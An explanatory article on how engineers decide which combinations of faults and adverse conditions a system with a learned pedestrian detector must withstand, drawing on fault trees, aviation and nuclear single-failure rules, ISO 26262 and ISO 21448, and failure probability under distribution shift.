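# Deciding which failure combinations a learned system must be robust to

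## What is a failure combination, and why must engineers choose among them?

A failure combination is a set of two or more faults, adverse conditions or hostile acts present in a system at the same time. Engineers who build aircraft, medical machines and vehicles must choose which combinations their designs will withstand, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of things that can go wrong. The choice is harder when the system contains a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing out as rules. In *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, a 2021 paper on software requirements, Kang argued that no practical system will be robust to every deviation in its surroundings. Each protective mechanism, such as a spare part or a monitor, also adds cost and complexity.

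A slow delivery vehicle, for example, might carry parcels along residential streets with nobody on board. Its forward-facing camera and lidar (a laser range sensor) feed one learned component, the pedestrian detector, which outputs a list of the people ahead and their positions. A conventional rule-based program brakes when anyone on the list is in or near the vehicle's path. That program has no other information about people, so if the list is wrong, the braking will be wrong too.

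### Faults, failures and failure modes

A *fault* is a defect or abnormal state in a part, such as a cracked lens or a mistake in a program. A *failure* is the loss or incorrect performance of a function the system needs. A fault may never lead to a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which established much of this vocabulary, calls a fault dormant until it produces an error in the system's state. For example, a crack at the edge of a camera lens may have no effect for months, until a pedestrian appears in that part of the image.

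Sources differ in how they use the word "fault". NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) uses it broadly enough to cover a drawbridge that opens at the wrong moment because its attendant gave the command then. The handbook counts this as a fault but not a failure of the bridge, because the bridge correctly followed the command. In the same broad sense, a braking program has a fault if it lets the car keep going because the detector sent it an empty list, even though the program is working correctly.

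*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, defines failure to include "both loss of function and malfunction". The two need to be considered separately, as a fuel system in NASA's handbook shows. Fuel reaches a motor through two parallel branches, each with two valves in series. NASA rates a failure to supply fuel when the motor needs it as catastrophic, and a failure to stop the flow one step lower. The flow is blocked if one valve in each branch sticks closed, which can happen with four different pairs of valves. It cannot be stopped if both valves in the same branch stick open, which can happen with only two pairs. Adding a third parallel branch would make blocked flow less likely but make it more likely that the flow could not be stopped.

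"No flow" and "flow that will not stop" are *failure modes*, or specific ways a part or system can fail. The pedestrian detector can fail in the same two broad ways. It can stop sending lists, in which case the braking program detects that no list has arrived and can stop the vehicle. Or it can keep sending lists on time and in the right format but leave out a child.

Learned detectors do fail in the second way, even when nothing is broken. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) tested YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf image detector, on a series of pedestrian scenes, changing one feature of the scene at a time. The detector failed systematically on children, failed at short distance and got worse in fog. It was also unreliable at detecting adults in the baseline scenes, so the size of each effect is uncertain. But children remained hard to detect when the brightness and contrast of clothing changed.

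A *latent failure* is one that goes undetected when it happens. It can persist until another failure occurs, so the two can overlap without starting at the same time. Suppose the lidar begins to return bad ranges on Monday and no check catches it. The camera may compensate until Friday, when the vehicle turns into low sun and both sensors are impaired at once.

Machine-learning researchers tend to start from the input instead of the part. They study *perturbations*, defined changes to an input such as blur, noise or an attacker's edit. In one common definition, an image classifier is robust if its answer stays the same under small perturbations. Kang objects that this starting point is too narrow. Pixels change because of something in the world, such as a knock to the camera, snowfall or a person tampering with a sign. Without a list of likely causes, nobody can tell which perturbations matter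 for a given system.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose engineers list twenty possible faults for the delivery vehicle. Checking each fault alone takes 20 checks, checking every pair takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190, and checking every triple takes 1,140. Since each fault can be either present or absent, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, including the one with no faults, and adding another fault would double that number.

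That count treats a speck of mud and a fully covered lens as the same fault. If each fault can be absent, mild or severe, the total rises to 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion. The 190 pairs become 380 if order matters. The number of possible timings is infinite, because the gap between two faults can be any length.

The same is true of real lists. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, took 22 factors that can degrade a car's camera, such as lens scratches, ageing electronics and an unstable power supply. They gave each factor two or three states and counted the feasible combinations within five groups, getting 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24. They did not combine the groups, but a scratched lens, poor light and an unstable power supply can occur at the same time. Multiplying the five counts gives about 80.6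 million states for one camera. At one second per state, testing them all would take more than two and a half years, for a single street scene and without lidar.

The states in that paper are illustrative, and a panel of experts might settle on fewer. Shahbeigi and colleagues also wrote down dependencies that rule out impossible combinations, but these shrank only one of the five groups, from 144 combinations to 108.

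The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a learned component's training examples serve as its specification. Nobody can collect data for every camera image paired with every possible set of lidar points, so the specification is always incomplete, even before anyone adds a fault.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Most of those million subsets are uninteresting because they either cause no accident or contain a smaller set that would have caused it anyway. A *fault tree* is a diagram for finding the ones that matter. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome, the *top event*, at the top and works backwards to its causes through two main kinds of junction. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if any one of them does.

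Here is a small tree for the delivery vehicle, on the assumption that the detector can find a person from either sensor alone:

- The detector omits a pedestrian in the vehicle's path (AND gate)
  - A: the lidar returns no usable points from the pedestrian
  - The camera image is unusable (OR gate)
    - B: mud covers the lens
    - C: low sun dazzles the camera

In symbols, the top event is A AND (B OR C), which expands to (A AND B) OR (A AND C). A *cut set* is any set of bottom events that is enough to cause the top event. Here the cut sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. A cut set is *minimal* if removing any member stops it from causing the top event, so only {A, B} and {A, C} are minimal. In a tree built only from AND and OR gates, an extra failure can never undo the harm, so an engineer who has dealt with the minimal cut sets has dealt with every combination that causes the top event.

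If the system also includes a computer that can freeze and keep repeating its last, empty list, a freeze causes the top event by itself, so the tree gains a minimal cut set with one member. NASA describes such single events as frequent weak links and the usual target of upgrades. Its handbook also reports that often only 10 to 20 per cent of the bottom events contribute significantly to the probability of the top event, which is why defending against a few chosen combinations can work.

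Designers of automated vehicles rely on AND gates even when they don't draw them. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, an engineer described running several algorithms in parallel because it is "very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian". This reasoning holds only if the algorithms miss different pedestrians. Thick fog can spoil the camera image and the lidar ranges together, which is a *common-cause failure*, where one event defeats several parts. The delivery vehicle has a further problem because its two sensors feed a single learned component. Engineers who draw an AND gate for these sensors are assuming that the component can find a person from the lidar alone, and they need experiments to check that.

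A fault tree leaves the choice of combinations to the analyst. NASA warns that a tree covers one top event and only the faults that the analyst judged realistic, so the analyst has already left some out before drawing the first gate. The other manual methods in the handbook are more limited. Failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from each part's possible failures to their consequences, does not cover combinations. The double failure matrix tabulates every pair of failures, but is feasible only for small systems.

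Software lets engineers analyze more combinations of faults, but the number is still limited. *Design Time and Run Time Formal Safety Analysis using Executable Models* (Habermaier, 2017) describes a tool that searches a model of a system for every minimal set of faults that can cause a hazard. Shortcuts reduce the number of sets the tool has to check, but in the worst case its running time still grows exponentially with the number of faults. The tool also can't find combinations involving faults that were left out of the model.

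### What a robustness requirement contains

*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of testing methods for machine learning in cars, quotes a standard definition of robustness as the degree to which a component works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. A *robustness requirement* makes this testable by stating which conditions the component must withstand, how it must behave under them, and how often it may fall short. For the delivery vehicle, a requirement might be that, with mud on the lens and the lidar working, the detector lists each person in the path early enough for the vehicle to stop, in all but a stated fraction of encounters. Avižienis and colleagues similarly ask that the specification of any dependable system state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for named classes of faults in a given environment.

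Published example requirements for learned components often include no allowance for failures. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) separates performance requirements, such as locating a feature to within 5 pixels, from robustness requirements, such as performing as required across a defined range of lighting. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose combining the two. In their example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must correctly locate the pedestrians on or near the crossing under all the conditions in a numbered row of a table. A tester would know which conditions to set up. But if the requirement is taken literally, a single missed pedestrian violates it, and the National Academies state that learned perception will never be perfect.

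If engineers consider too narrow a set of conditions, people can get hurt under the conditions they left out. Kang recounts how software in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, mishandled the timing when an operator changed the settings quickly, and patients received fatal overdoses. Engineers can also narrow the set deliberately and state the limit openly. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, limits the system to people who are upright. The requirement excludes somebody who has fallen in the road, and critics can object to that limit because the document states it.

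Requiring robustness to too many failure combinations also causes problems. The first robustness requirement for SMIRK is that the detector perform as required in "all situations" that the vehicle may encounter within its *operational design domain*, the conditions under which a system is specified to operate. No finite number of tests could confirm that claim, though one failure would refute it. Excessive requirements can also waste money. The planned US air traffic control system AAS was initially allowed only 3 seconds of complete outage per year, which a new contract in 1994 relaxed to 5 minutes. Avižienis and colleagues cite the original limit as an unjustifiably high requirement in a project whose collapse wasted $1.5 billion, though they also blame organisational incompetence. Performance can also suffer, since a detector tuned to catch every dim shape will stop the delivery vehicle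 for dustbins and shadows. Habermaier describes the usual rule, which is to stop when the money and effort needed to reduce a risk further are greatly out of proportion to the reduction.

Three groups of specialists set this boundary. Reliability engineers consider how likely a combination is and how much harm it would do, and use cut-off rules to decide which combinations a design may ignore. They mostly leave attackers to others. The FAA, for example, counts icing and bird strikes as external events but excludes sabotage. Adversarial-robustness researchers set likelihood aside. They fix a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and look for the worst input possible under it. Red teams, the people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf, agree a scope with the owner and try what they can in the time available. The groups have had little effect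 on each other's lists. For example, "malicious attacks" is one of 22 rows in Shahbeigi and colleagues' camera table, and its only possible states are false and true.

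## How does safety engineering decide which faults to assume together?

Reliability engineers use three kinds of cut-off rules to limit the combinations they have to consider. A counting rule sets how many failures a design must survive, usually one, however unlikely they are. A probability rule lets engineers leave out a combination if they can show it is rare enough for the harm it would do. A named-event rule lists particular events, such as a break in a large pipe, and requires the design to cope with each one. Regulators usually combine these rules. Aircraft rules combine a count with a probability, nuclear rules combine a count with named events, and car makers sort faults by number and then add up their rates.

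*Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024) calls a regulation deterministic if it assesses safety without considering how probable an event is, and risk-informed if it considers both probability and consequence. Counting rules and lists of named events are deterministic in this sense. The regulators who wrote them presumably had some idea of what was likely, but engineers can apply them without estimating any probabilities.

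### Aircraft: no single failure, and one in a billion

For large aircraft, the FAA's 2024 guidance starts with single failures. Engineers must assume that any single element, component or connection can fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and the result must not be catastrophic. *Catastrophic* means that two or more people would die, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Showing that a part almost never fails is therefore not enough if its failure would bring down the aircraft.

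The FAA counts any set of failures as a *single failure* if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent of each other. For example, if two flight computers share a power supply, the loss of both counts as one failure.

If engineers applied this rule to the delivery vehicle and treated any pedestrian's death as catastrophic, they would have to reject a design in which one frozen computer can keep repeating an empty list of pedestrians, no matter how rarely the computer froze.

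The average probability of each catastrophic condition, whatever combination of failures causes it, must also be on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. The limit is one in ten million for *hazardous* conditions, which could kill a small number of people, and one in 100,000 for *major* ones, which significantly reduce safety margins. A single aircraft flying continuously would take about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so nobody can confirm the strictest figure with test flights. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts, often using a fault tree.

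The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10 per cent of them, which gave one in ten million. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic system conditions and divided the allowance equally among them:

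10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 100 conditions were an assumption, made because adding up every hazard was impractical. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have one catastrophe per million hours from its systems alone. The FAA does not present the figure as a target for accident rates. It has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. That record is evidence for the whole method, including the single-failure rule and engineers' judgement, not for the figure alone.

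### A hidden failure plus one more

A design can meet both limits and still leave aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods. Suppose a backup valve fails without the crew knowing and is broken for a tenth of the fleet's flying time, while the main valve fails once in 100 million hours. The two failures coincide at a rate of 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within the limit, but one flight in ten takes off without a working backup.

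The FAA has an extra rule for pairs of this kind. It applies when two failures would together be catastrophic and either of them could stay latent for more than one flight. Engineers must first try to remove the problem, for instance by adding a monitor that reports the hidden failure, and must justify any decision not to. If the pair remains, they have to meet three numerical limits:

- The probability that the latent failure is present must be no more than 1/1000. Engineers estimate it by multiplying the failure rate by the exposure time, which is how long the failure can last before a check finds it.
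- Once the latent failure is present, the remaining failures that would complete the catastrophe must have a combined rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.
- All the combinations that cause the same catastrophe must still add up to a rate on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

A design cannot be at both of the first two limits at once, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ is 10⁻⁸, which is ten times too high. If the latent failure has a probability of 1/1000, the remaining failure can occur at most about once in a million hours. If the remaining failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the latent failure's probability must be 1/10,000 or less.

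For the delivery vehicle, the first limit would determine how often somebody has to test the lidar. Suppose the lidar fails silently once in 10,000 hours of driving. With a test every 50 hours, the product of the failure rate and the test interval is 50/10,000, or 1/200, which is five times the limit. With a test every 10 hours, the product is 1/1000, which equals the limit.

The FAA's worked example has seven minimal cut sets and a flight time of 2.5 hours. In the table, A stands for an active failure, which is evident when it happens, and L for a latent one.

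| Failures combined | Probability per flight | Result under the rule for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and L1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Fails: L1 has a probability of 4/1000 |
| A2 and L3 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails: A2 occurs at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| A4 and L3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fails: once L3 is present, A2 and A4 together exceed 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| A4 and L5 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Passes |
| A2 and A5 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Rule does not apply: neither failure is latent |
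| A3 and L4 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | Passes |
| A2, L1 and L2 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Rule does not apply: three failures |

The seven probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so the design meets the one-in-a-billion limit. However, three of its seven combinations fail the rule for pairs. L1 occurs four times per million hours, and maintenance staff check for it every 1,000 hours. Checking every 250 hours would reduce the probability that L1 occurs between checks to 1/1000.

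The rule covers only pairs of failures, so it doesn't apply to the last row, even though L1 and L2 are both latent and L1 breaks the 1/1000 limit in the first row. A broader FAA requirement still covers most latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, however many other failures it takes. Engineers must eliminate these latent failures where practical and otherwise limit how long each one can last, normally by meeting the same 1/1000 limit or by showing that it lasts no more than one flight. If they can show that the 1/1000 limit is impractical, they must still keep that time as short as possible.

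### Weather and other conditions

Engineers also have to decide which outside conditions to combine with a failure. If an aircraft is designed for a condition, such as flying in cloud or landing in very low visibility, the FAA usually wants them to give it a probability of 1, which means assuming it is present when the failure happens. For some less common conditions, the FAA publishes probabilities that manufacturers can use without further justification, such as 1 in 100 per flight hour for icing from unusually large droplets and 1 in 100,000 for the strongest gust that the structure must withstand. Manufacturers can propose other values if they have the data. They must also check that the condition and the failure are independent, since ice, for instance, might cause the failure that makes ice dangerous.

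The FAA generally does not accept a design in which one failure combined with one such condition would be catastrophic. Engineers can leave out the combination if the condition lies outside the normal flight envelope or is extremely remote, meaning it occurs on the order of once per ten million flight hours or less often. Cargo compartment fires are rare enough, at about 3.5 per 100 million flight hours. A cargo fire-protection system may therefore have no backup, as long as single failures that disable it meet the limit for major failure conditions.

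This approach changes how we should read the delivery vehicle's fault tree. One minimal cut set in that tree had two members: a lidar that returns no points from the pedestrian, and low sun that dazzles the camera. But low sun occurs on most clear mornings, and the vehicle has to drive in it. If we treat its probability as 1, the pair becomes a single failure in an ordinary condition, and the design would not be acceptable.

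The published values are sometimes very uncertain. For a flight condition that requires a stall warning, the FAA lists both 1 in 100 flights, from in-service observation, and 4 in a million flights, from research by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, a difference of a factor of 2,500. A combination that includes this condition could easily pass with one figure and fail with the other.

### Failures that engineers may dismiss

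The single-failure rule has one exception. Engineers can treat a failure mode as not foreseeable if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it "simply would not occur" unless it accompanied an unrelated failure that would itself be catastrophic. The FAA forbids probabilistic methods in making this judgement. Otherwise, a manufacturer could excuse any single failure by calculating a low enough probability for it, and the rule would become a probability limit.

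The judgement depends on experience that engineers share. They share such experience with solid steel brackets, for example, but it is much harder to tell what all experienced engineers would agree on for a new kind of part.

The FAA has also exempted a few items from these requirements because it could not find a sensible way to apply them. Evacuations vary so much that it could not define suitable scenarios for escape routes and emergency lighting, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for this equipment instead.

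### Nuclear reactors: a named event plus a single failure

Nuclear regulators start from *design-basis events*, the named events that a reactor's safety systems must handle, such as a large break in the coolant pipes. They then add the *single-failure criterion*, which requires the safety systems to still work if any one failure occurs in them while they are responding to the event.

The combination that engineers have to assume is larger than the name suggests. Basic and Vrbanic (2015), in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a study for Canada's nuclear regulator, list what usually goes into it besides the event:

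- the single failure and every other failure that it causes
- every identifiable failure that the plant has no way of detecting, including failures in parts that nobody tests
- every failure or unwanted action that causes the event or results from it

The nuclear criterion treats latent (hidden) failures more strictly than aviation rules do. The FAA lets engineers take into account that a latent failure is probably absent. Under the nuclear criterion, as Basic and Vrbanic describe it, engineers assume that any failure they cannot detect has already happened.

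The criterion is looser for *passive* components, which have no moving parts and need no command, such as pipes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lets designers leave out the failure of a passive component if they can show with high confidence that the failure is very unlikely and that the event would not affect the component's function. This exemption makes a counting rule depend partly on likelihood, which the FAA avoids by barring probabilistic methods. The IAEA does require engineers to count *spurious action*, in which equipment operates without a command, as a type of failure.

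Engineers can also assume too few simultaneous faults. Some operators of US plants assumed that a fire in the electrical cables would set off only one spurious action. Others assumed several, but one at a time, with enough time between them for staff to deal with each. Cable fire tests by two industry bodies, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute, showed that the one-at-a-time assumption was not credible, because a single fire can produce several faults within moments.

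The effect of the criterion also depends on what engineers apply it to. Basic and Vrbanic note that the IAEA's requirement refers to a "safety group", meaning all the equipment that responds to a particular event, while the rest of the document refers to safety systems. A design can satisfy the criterion for a group by having one system stand in for another, but if the criterion applies to each system, every system needs its own spare equipment. Canada's CANDU reactors traditionally applied it to the group. *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR)* (Nie, Stretch and colleagues, 2006) reports that CANDU designers provided two sets of systems that could perform the essential safety functions, to meet a probabilistic safety goal.

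### The NRC's search for an alternative

In 2003 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked its staff to look at replacing the single-failure criterion with one that took risk into account. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the results in a letter, *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005). The committee credited the criterion with making engineers look systematically for weak points, which had generally led to robust designs. But operating experience and risk analyses had shown that meeting the criterion did not always make safety systems reliable enough. Spare equipment alone may not protect a plant against common-cause failures, several independent failures, several human errors, or the loss of support systems.

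The NRC had already added requirements to address these gaps. One rule covers station blackout, the loss of alternating-current power to a plant, and another covers a reactor's failure to shut down automatically during a disturbance. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC also required more dependable backup feedwater systems at one type of reactor.

The criterion could also demand too much. NRC staff used computer models of plants to estimate how removing redundancy would change the expected frequency of reactor core damage. The effect varied by two orders of magnitude between systems, from a large increase to almost no change. A rule that requires redundancy everywhere therefore makes operators pay for some equipment that hardly improves safety. However, these results are limited by the weaknesses of the risk models. If a model leaves out a type of failure, spare equipment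 that protects against it will look useless.

The staff compared the existing approach, in which the NRC dealt with problems one at a time, with three alternatives:

- Engineers would use estimated frequencies to choose which sequences of failures to analyse. They could drop rare sequences, including the assumed single failure, if they showed that everything they had dropped was also rare when added together.
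- The NRC would sort plant systems by their importance to safety and relax the redundancy requirements for the less important ones.
- Operators would set a reliability target for each safety function and show that it was met. Functions that respond to frequent events would need more redundancy and more variety of equipment than functions for rare events.

The first alternative's condition on the total matters because many rare sequences can add up to a substantial risk. An operator who dropped 1,000 sequences, each with a frequency of one in ten million per year, would be ignoring a combined risk of one in 10,000 per year.

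Neither the staff nor the committee was ready to recommend any of the three alternatives. The alternatives would have required considerably more resources than the existing approach, and the staff had not yet consulted enough of the people affected. The NRC released the finished paper, *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion*, in August 2005. In May 2006 it announced that it would consider the question as part of a possible new set of licensing rules for reactors.

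### Cars: faults in ones and twos

Car makers use ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers give each hazard a grade from A to D, based on how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the situation, and whether they could control it. They then classify random hardware faults by how many faults are needed to cause the hazard.

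*Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO 26262* (2016), a conference paper reprinted by the magazine *In Compliance*, applies the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 to electric power steering. The hazard is that the motor turns the wheels when the driver has not asked it to. The motor's drive circuit can cause this by itself if it lets through too much current, and the paper puts the rate at 28 failures per billion hours. Without protection, this would be a *single-point fault*, and it alone would exceed the target for a grade D hazard, which is fewer than 10 failures per billion hours for all random hardware failures together.

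The design in the paper therefore includes a *safety mechanism*. Sensors measure the current, and if it is implausibly high, a relay cuts off the power. The paper estimates that this check catches 90 per cent of the circuit's failures, which divides the 28 into two parts:

- The 2.8 failures per billion hours that the check misses are *residual faults*. They cause the hazard directly.
- The other 25.2 cause it only if the safety mechanism has already failed, for example because the relay is stuck. These are *dual-point faults*.

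Pairs of faults add very little to the hazard rate. Suppose the relay gets stuck at a rate of 100 times per billion hours, a figure chosen here for illustration, and nobody tests it during the car's 9,500 hours of use. Averaged over that time, the probability that it is already stuck is about 0.0005. Pairs of faults then cause the hazard about 0.012 times per billion hours, less than a two-hundredth of the residual rate. In the paper's design, the car also tests the relay at every start, which makes these pairs even rarer. Engineers who want to make this steering system safer should try to catch more of the faults behind the residual rate of 2.8 per billion hours before they address combinations.

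The same reasoning supports paying little attention to triples, because each further independent fault multiplies the rate by another small number. ISO's guidelines to the standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), list six classes of random hardware fault: single-point, residual, three kinds of dual-point fault, and safe. No class is specifically for faults that matter only in threes. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary from the engineering software company Ansys, notes that the dual-point failures covered by the standard include at least those in which, as in the steering example, one fault affects a part and the other affects the mechanism that protects it.

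The FAA's worked example shows that triples are not always negligible. Its one triple has a probability of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, about sixty times that of the rarest pair, because two of its failures are latent and can go unnoticed, one for 100 hours and the other for 1,000. The number of failures in a combination is therefore a poor guide to its probability when some can stay hidden for a long time.

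### What each kind of rule misses

Counting rules treat likely and unlikely failures alike. Suppose one part has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a trip, and two others each have a one-in-1,000 chance and fail independently. Those two will fail together on one trip in a million, a thousand times as often as the first part fails. But engineers following a rule that considers only single failures would guard against the first part's failure and ignore the pair. Such a rule can also miss failures that are minor or major individually but catastrophic together. The FAA warns about these combinations and asks engineers to look for them across the whole aircraft.

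Counting rules work without failure data. An engineer can check what happens when a valve sticks without knowing how often valves stick. This is useful because failure data is often poor, and the FAA acknowledges that component failure rates are typically not precise enough for accurate estimates. That is a good reason to keep a counting rule, but a count of one leaves out likely pairs of failures, so the rule isn't enough on its own. The FAA's limit on total probability covers those pairs.

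Probability rules depend on engineers being able to estimate how likely each fault is. The steering paper points out that random hardware failures have rates, whereas design and software mistakes do not follow the same statistics and can be left out of the analysis. It also cites evidence that analysts tend to believe events are independent after drawing them separately in a fault tree, even when observation shows that the events are correlated. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew mistakes, so engineers can assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive.

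The FAA uses calculated failure rates to support engineering judgement, not to replace it. A rate below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Engineers must also justify their assumptions and allow for uncertainty. For mistakes in design and software, both the FAA and ISO rely mainly on controlling how engineers develop and check the system, so a figure such as 10⁻⁹ describes only part of the risk. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions but not how well a system performs when nothing is broken. It therefore excludes cases such as a pedestrian detector that works as built but misses a child.

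Named-event rules miss whatever is not on the list, and they can lead engineers to focus on the wrong places. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found that requiring a single failure on top of some design-basis accidents drew attention to very rare sequences that might contribute little risk. Pessimistic assumptions do not always help either. Basic and Vrbanic caution that an assumption that is conservative for one system may be the opposite for another, since overheating and overcooling, for instance, call for different worst cases. They add that excessive caution can constrain components in ways that make them less reliable.

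Naming events makes clear what the design has to survive. Engineers can calculate the effects of a particular pipe break, and a regulator can check their work. Designing for a severe event with generous safety margins can also protect against many milder ones that nobody has analysed. Regulators can add events to the list, as the NRC did with its blackout rule, but they might not do so until experience has exposed a gap. Events beyond the design basis therefore need separate treatment.

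## What changes when the component is learned?

Counting rules and probability rules both fit a learned component poorly. It can fail to detect a child while every part of the vehicle is working, so there is no broken part to count. It also has no failure rate of its own for an engineer to look up.

### Why a trained model has no fixed failure rate

Relays wear out, and among thousands of identical ones, a few will stick in any month. Engineers can divide that number by the hours of use to get a failure rate. Heat and vibration change the rate, but it remains largely a property of the relay.

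A trained model that has stopped learning does not wear out. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that such a model is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, whether right or wrong. If the delivery vehicle's pedestrian detector misses a child in an image, it and every other copy of the detector will miss the child every time they receive that image.

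Chance enters through the world, which determines which images arrive. Pai therefore defines the model's failure probability as the proportion of inputs it gets wrong, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. For continuous inputs this is an integral:

P(failure) = ∫ e(x) p(x) dx

Here x is an input and p(x) is the probability density of x in use. The error indicator e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Training determines e(x), but p(x) depends on where and when people use the model.

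Suppose the same detector works in two towns. The figures below are invented, and they count only images that contain a pedestrian.

| Condition | Images the detector gets wrong | Share of images in town A | Share of images in town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 95% | 60% |
| Low sun | 2% | 4% | 15% |
| Fog | 10% | 1% | 25% |

In town A the failure probability is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.28 per cent. In town B the same detector has a failure probability of 2.86 per cent, about ten times as high. Even in town A, foggy images account for more than a third of the errors, though they make up only 1 per cent of the images.

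The National Academies use the term *distribution shift* for a mismatch between the training data and the data a system receives in use. Their example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed at a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans. Learning algorithms tend to reach a low average error by allowing more errors on rare cases, so the error rate rises when those cases become common.

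This also affects fault trees. Suppose the lidar is out of action in one encounter in 1,000. An engineer who multiplied that by the detector's average error rate in town A would expect the detector to miss a pedestrian with the lidar out about 2.75 times per million encounters. But if the detector missed 20 per cent of pedestrians when it had only the camera, the rate would be 200 per million. The correct calculation is the probability that the lidar is out multiplied by the detector's error rate when the lidar is out, which engineers can only measure by testing without the lidar. Each failure combination in the tree needs its own error rate.

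They also need the input distribution, p(x), which is hard to obtain. Burton (2022) writes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that for systems such as automated vehicles this distribution "can never be perfectly characterized". Any failure rate is therefore an approximation. The simplest estimate, the fraction of test images that the model gets wrong, treats every test image as equally likely. If half of them show fog, the estimate will be wrong for both towns.

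Engineers can change p(x) by changing the vehicle's operational design domain. If the operator in town B keeps the vehicle indoors in fog, the failure probability falls from 2.86 to 0.48 per cent. However, this depends on detecting the fog. The National Academies warn that the part that checks whether a system is inside its domain may rely on learned perception, which also makes mistakes.

Pai argues that, for safety purposes, engineers should include abnormal and extreme inputs in both the domain and its input distribution, and that a failure on an abnormal input shows they defined the two inadequately. Machine-learning researchers usually treat robustness to disturbed inputs as separate from performance on ordinary new ones. On Pai's view, engineers who decide that the detector must cope with mud and low sun together have to include that combination in the domain and estimate how often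 it occurs.

### Triggering conditions

Fog and low sun are *triggering conditions*, circumstances that expose a weakness in a system even though no part has failed. The main standard for them in road vehicles is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It calls the weakness a *functional insufficiency*, which means that either the specification is incomplete or a component does not perform well enough. A detector trained on too few foggy images always has this weakness, but it causes harm only in fog.

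Engineers who follow the standard work through these steps:

1. They describe what the system should do and the known limits of its sensors and algorithms.
2. They identify the hazards and set acceptance criteria for the risk that will remain.
3. They look for possible insufficiencies and triggering conditions in sensing, planning and actuation, and judge whether the system responds acceptably.
4. Where it does not, they modify the system, restrict its use or hand control to a person.
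5. They test the known hazardous scenarios, then look for unknown ones and estimate the risk from those.
6. They decide whether to release the system, and keep watching for new problems once it is in use.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how this process sorts scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. The process aims to reduce the risk from both hazardous groups. Known scenarios include a fog bank that engineers have tested, and unknown ones include an odd reflection that nobody has thought of.

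The process has no equivalent of aviation's single-failure rule or fixed probability limits, so developers choose the acceptance criteria. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles for choosing them, such as requiring the system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, or reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. Developers then turn the criteria into measurable targets for each class of scenario.

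A situation that drops out of a fault-based analysis can still need assessment under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm considered a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their scenario, the car's perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for a motorway, and the driver accepts the offer of hands-off driving. Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, they rated the harm as severe but the situation as uncommon, and they held the driver responsible for checking the road. This gave the lowest classification, which requires no special safety measures. Under ISO 21448, they did not score how common the situation was. They had to assess the remaining risk because someone could be hurt and the driver might not regain control.

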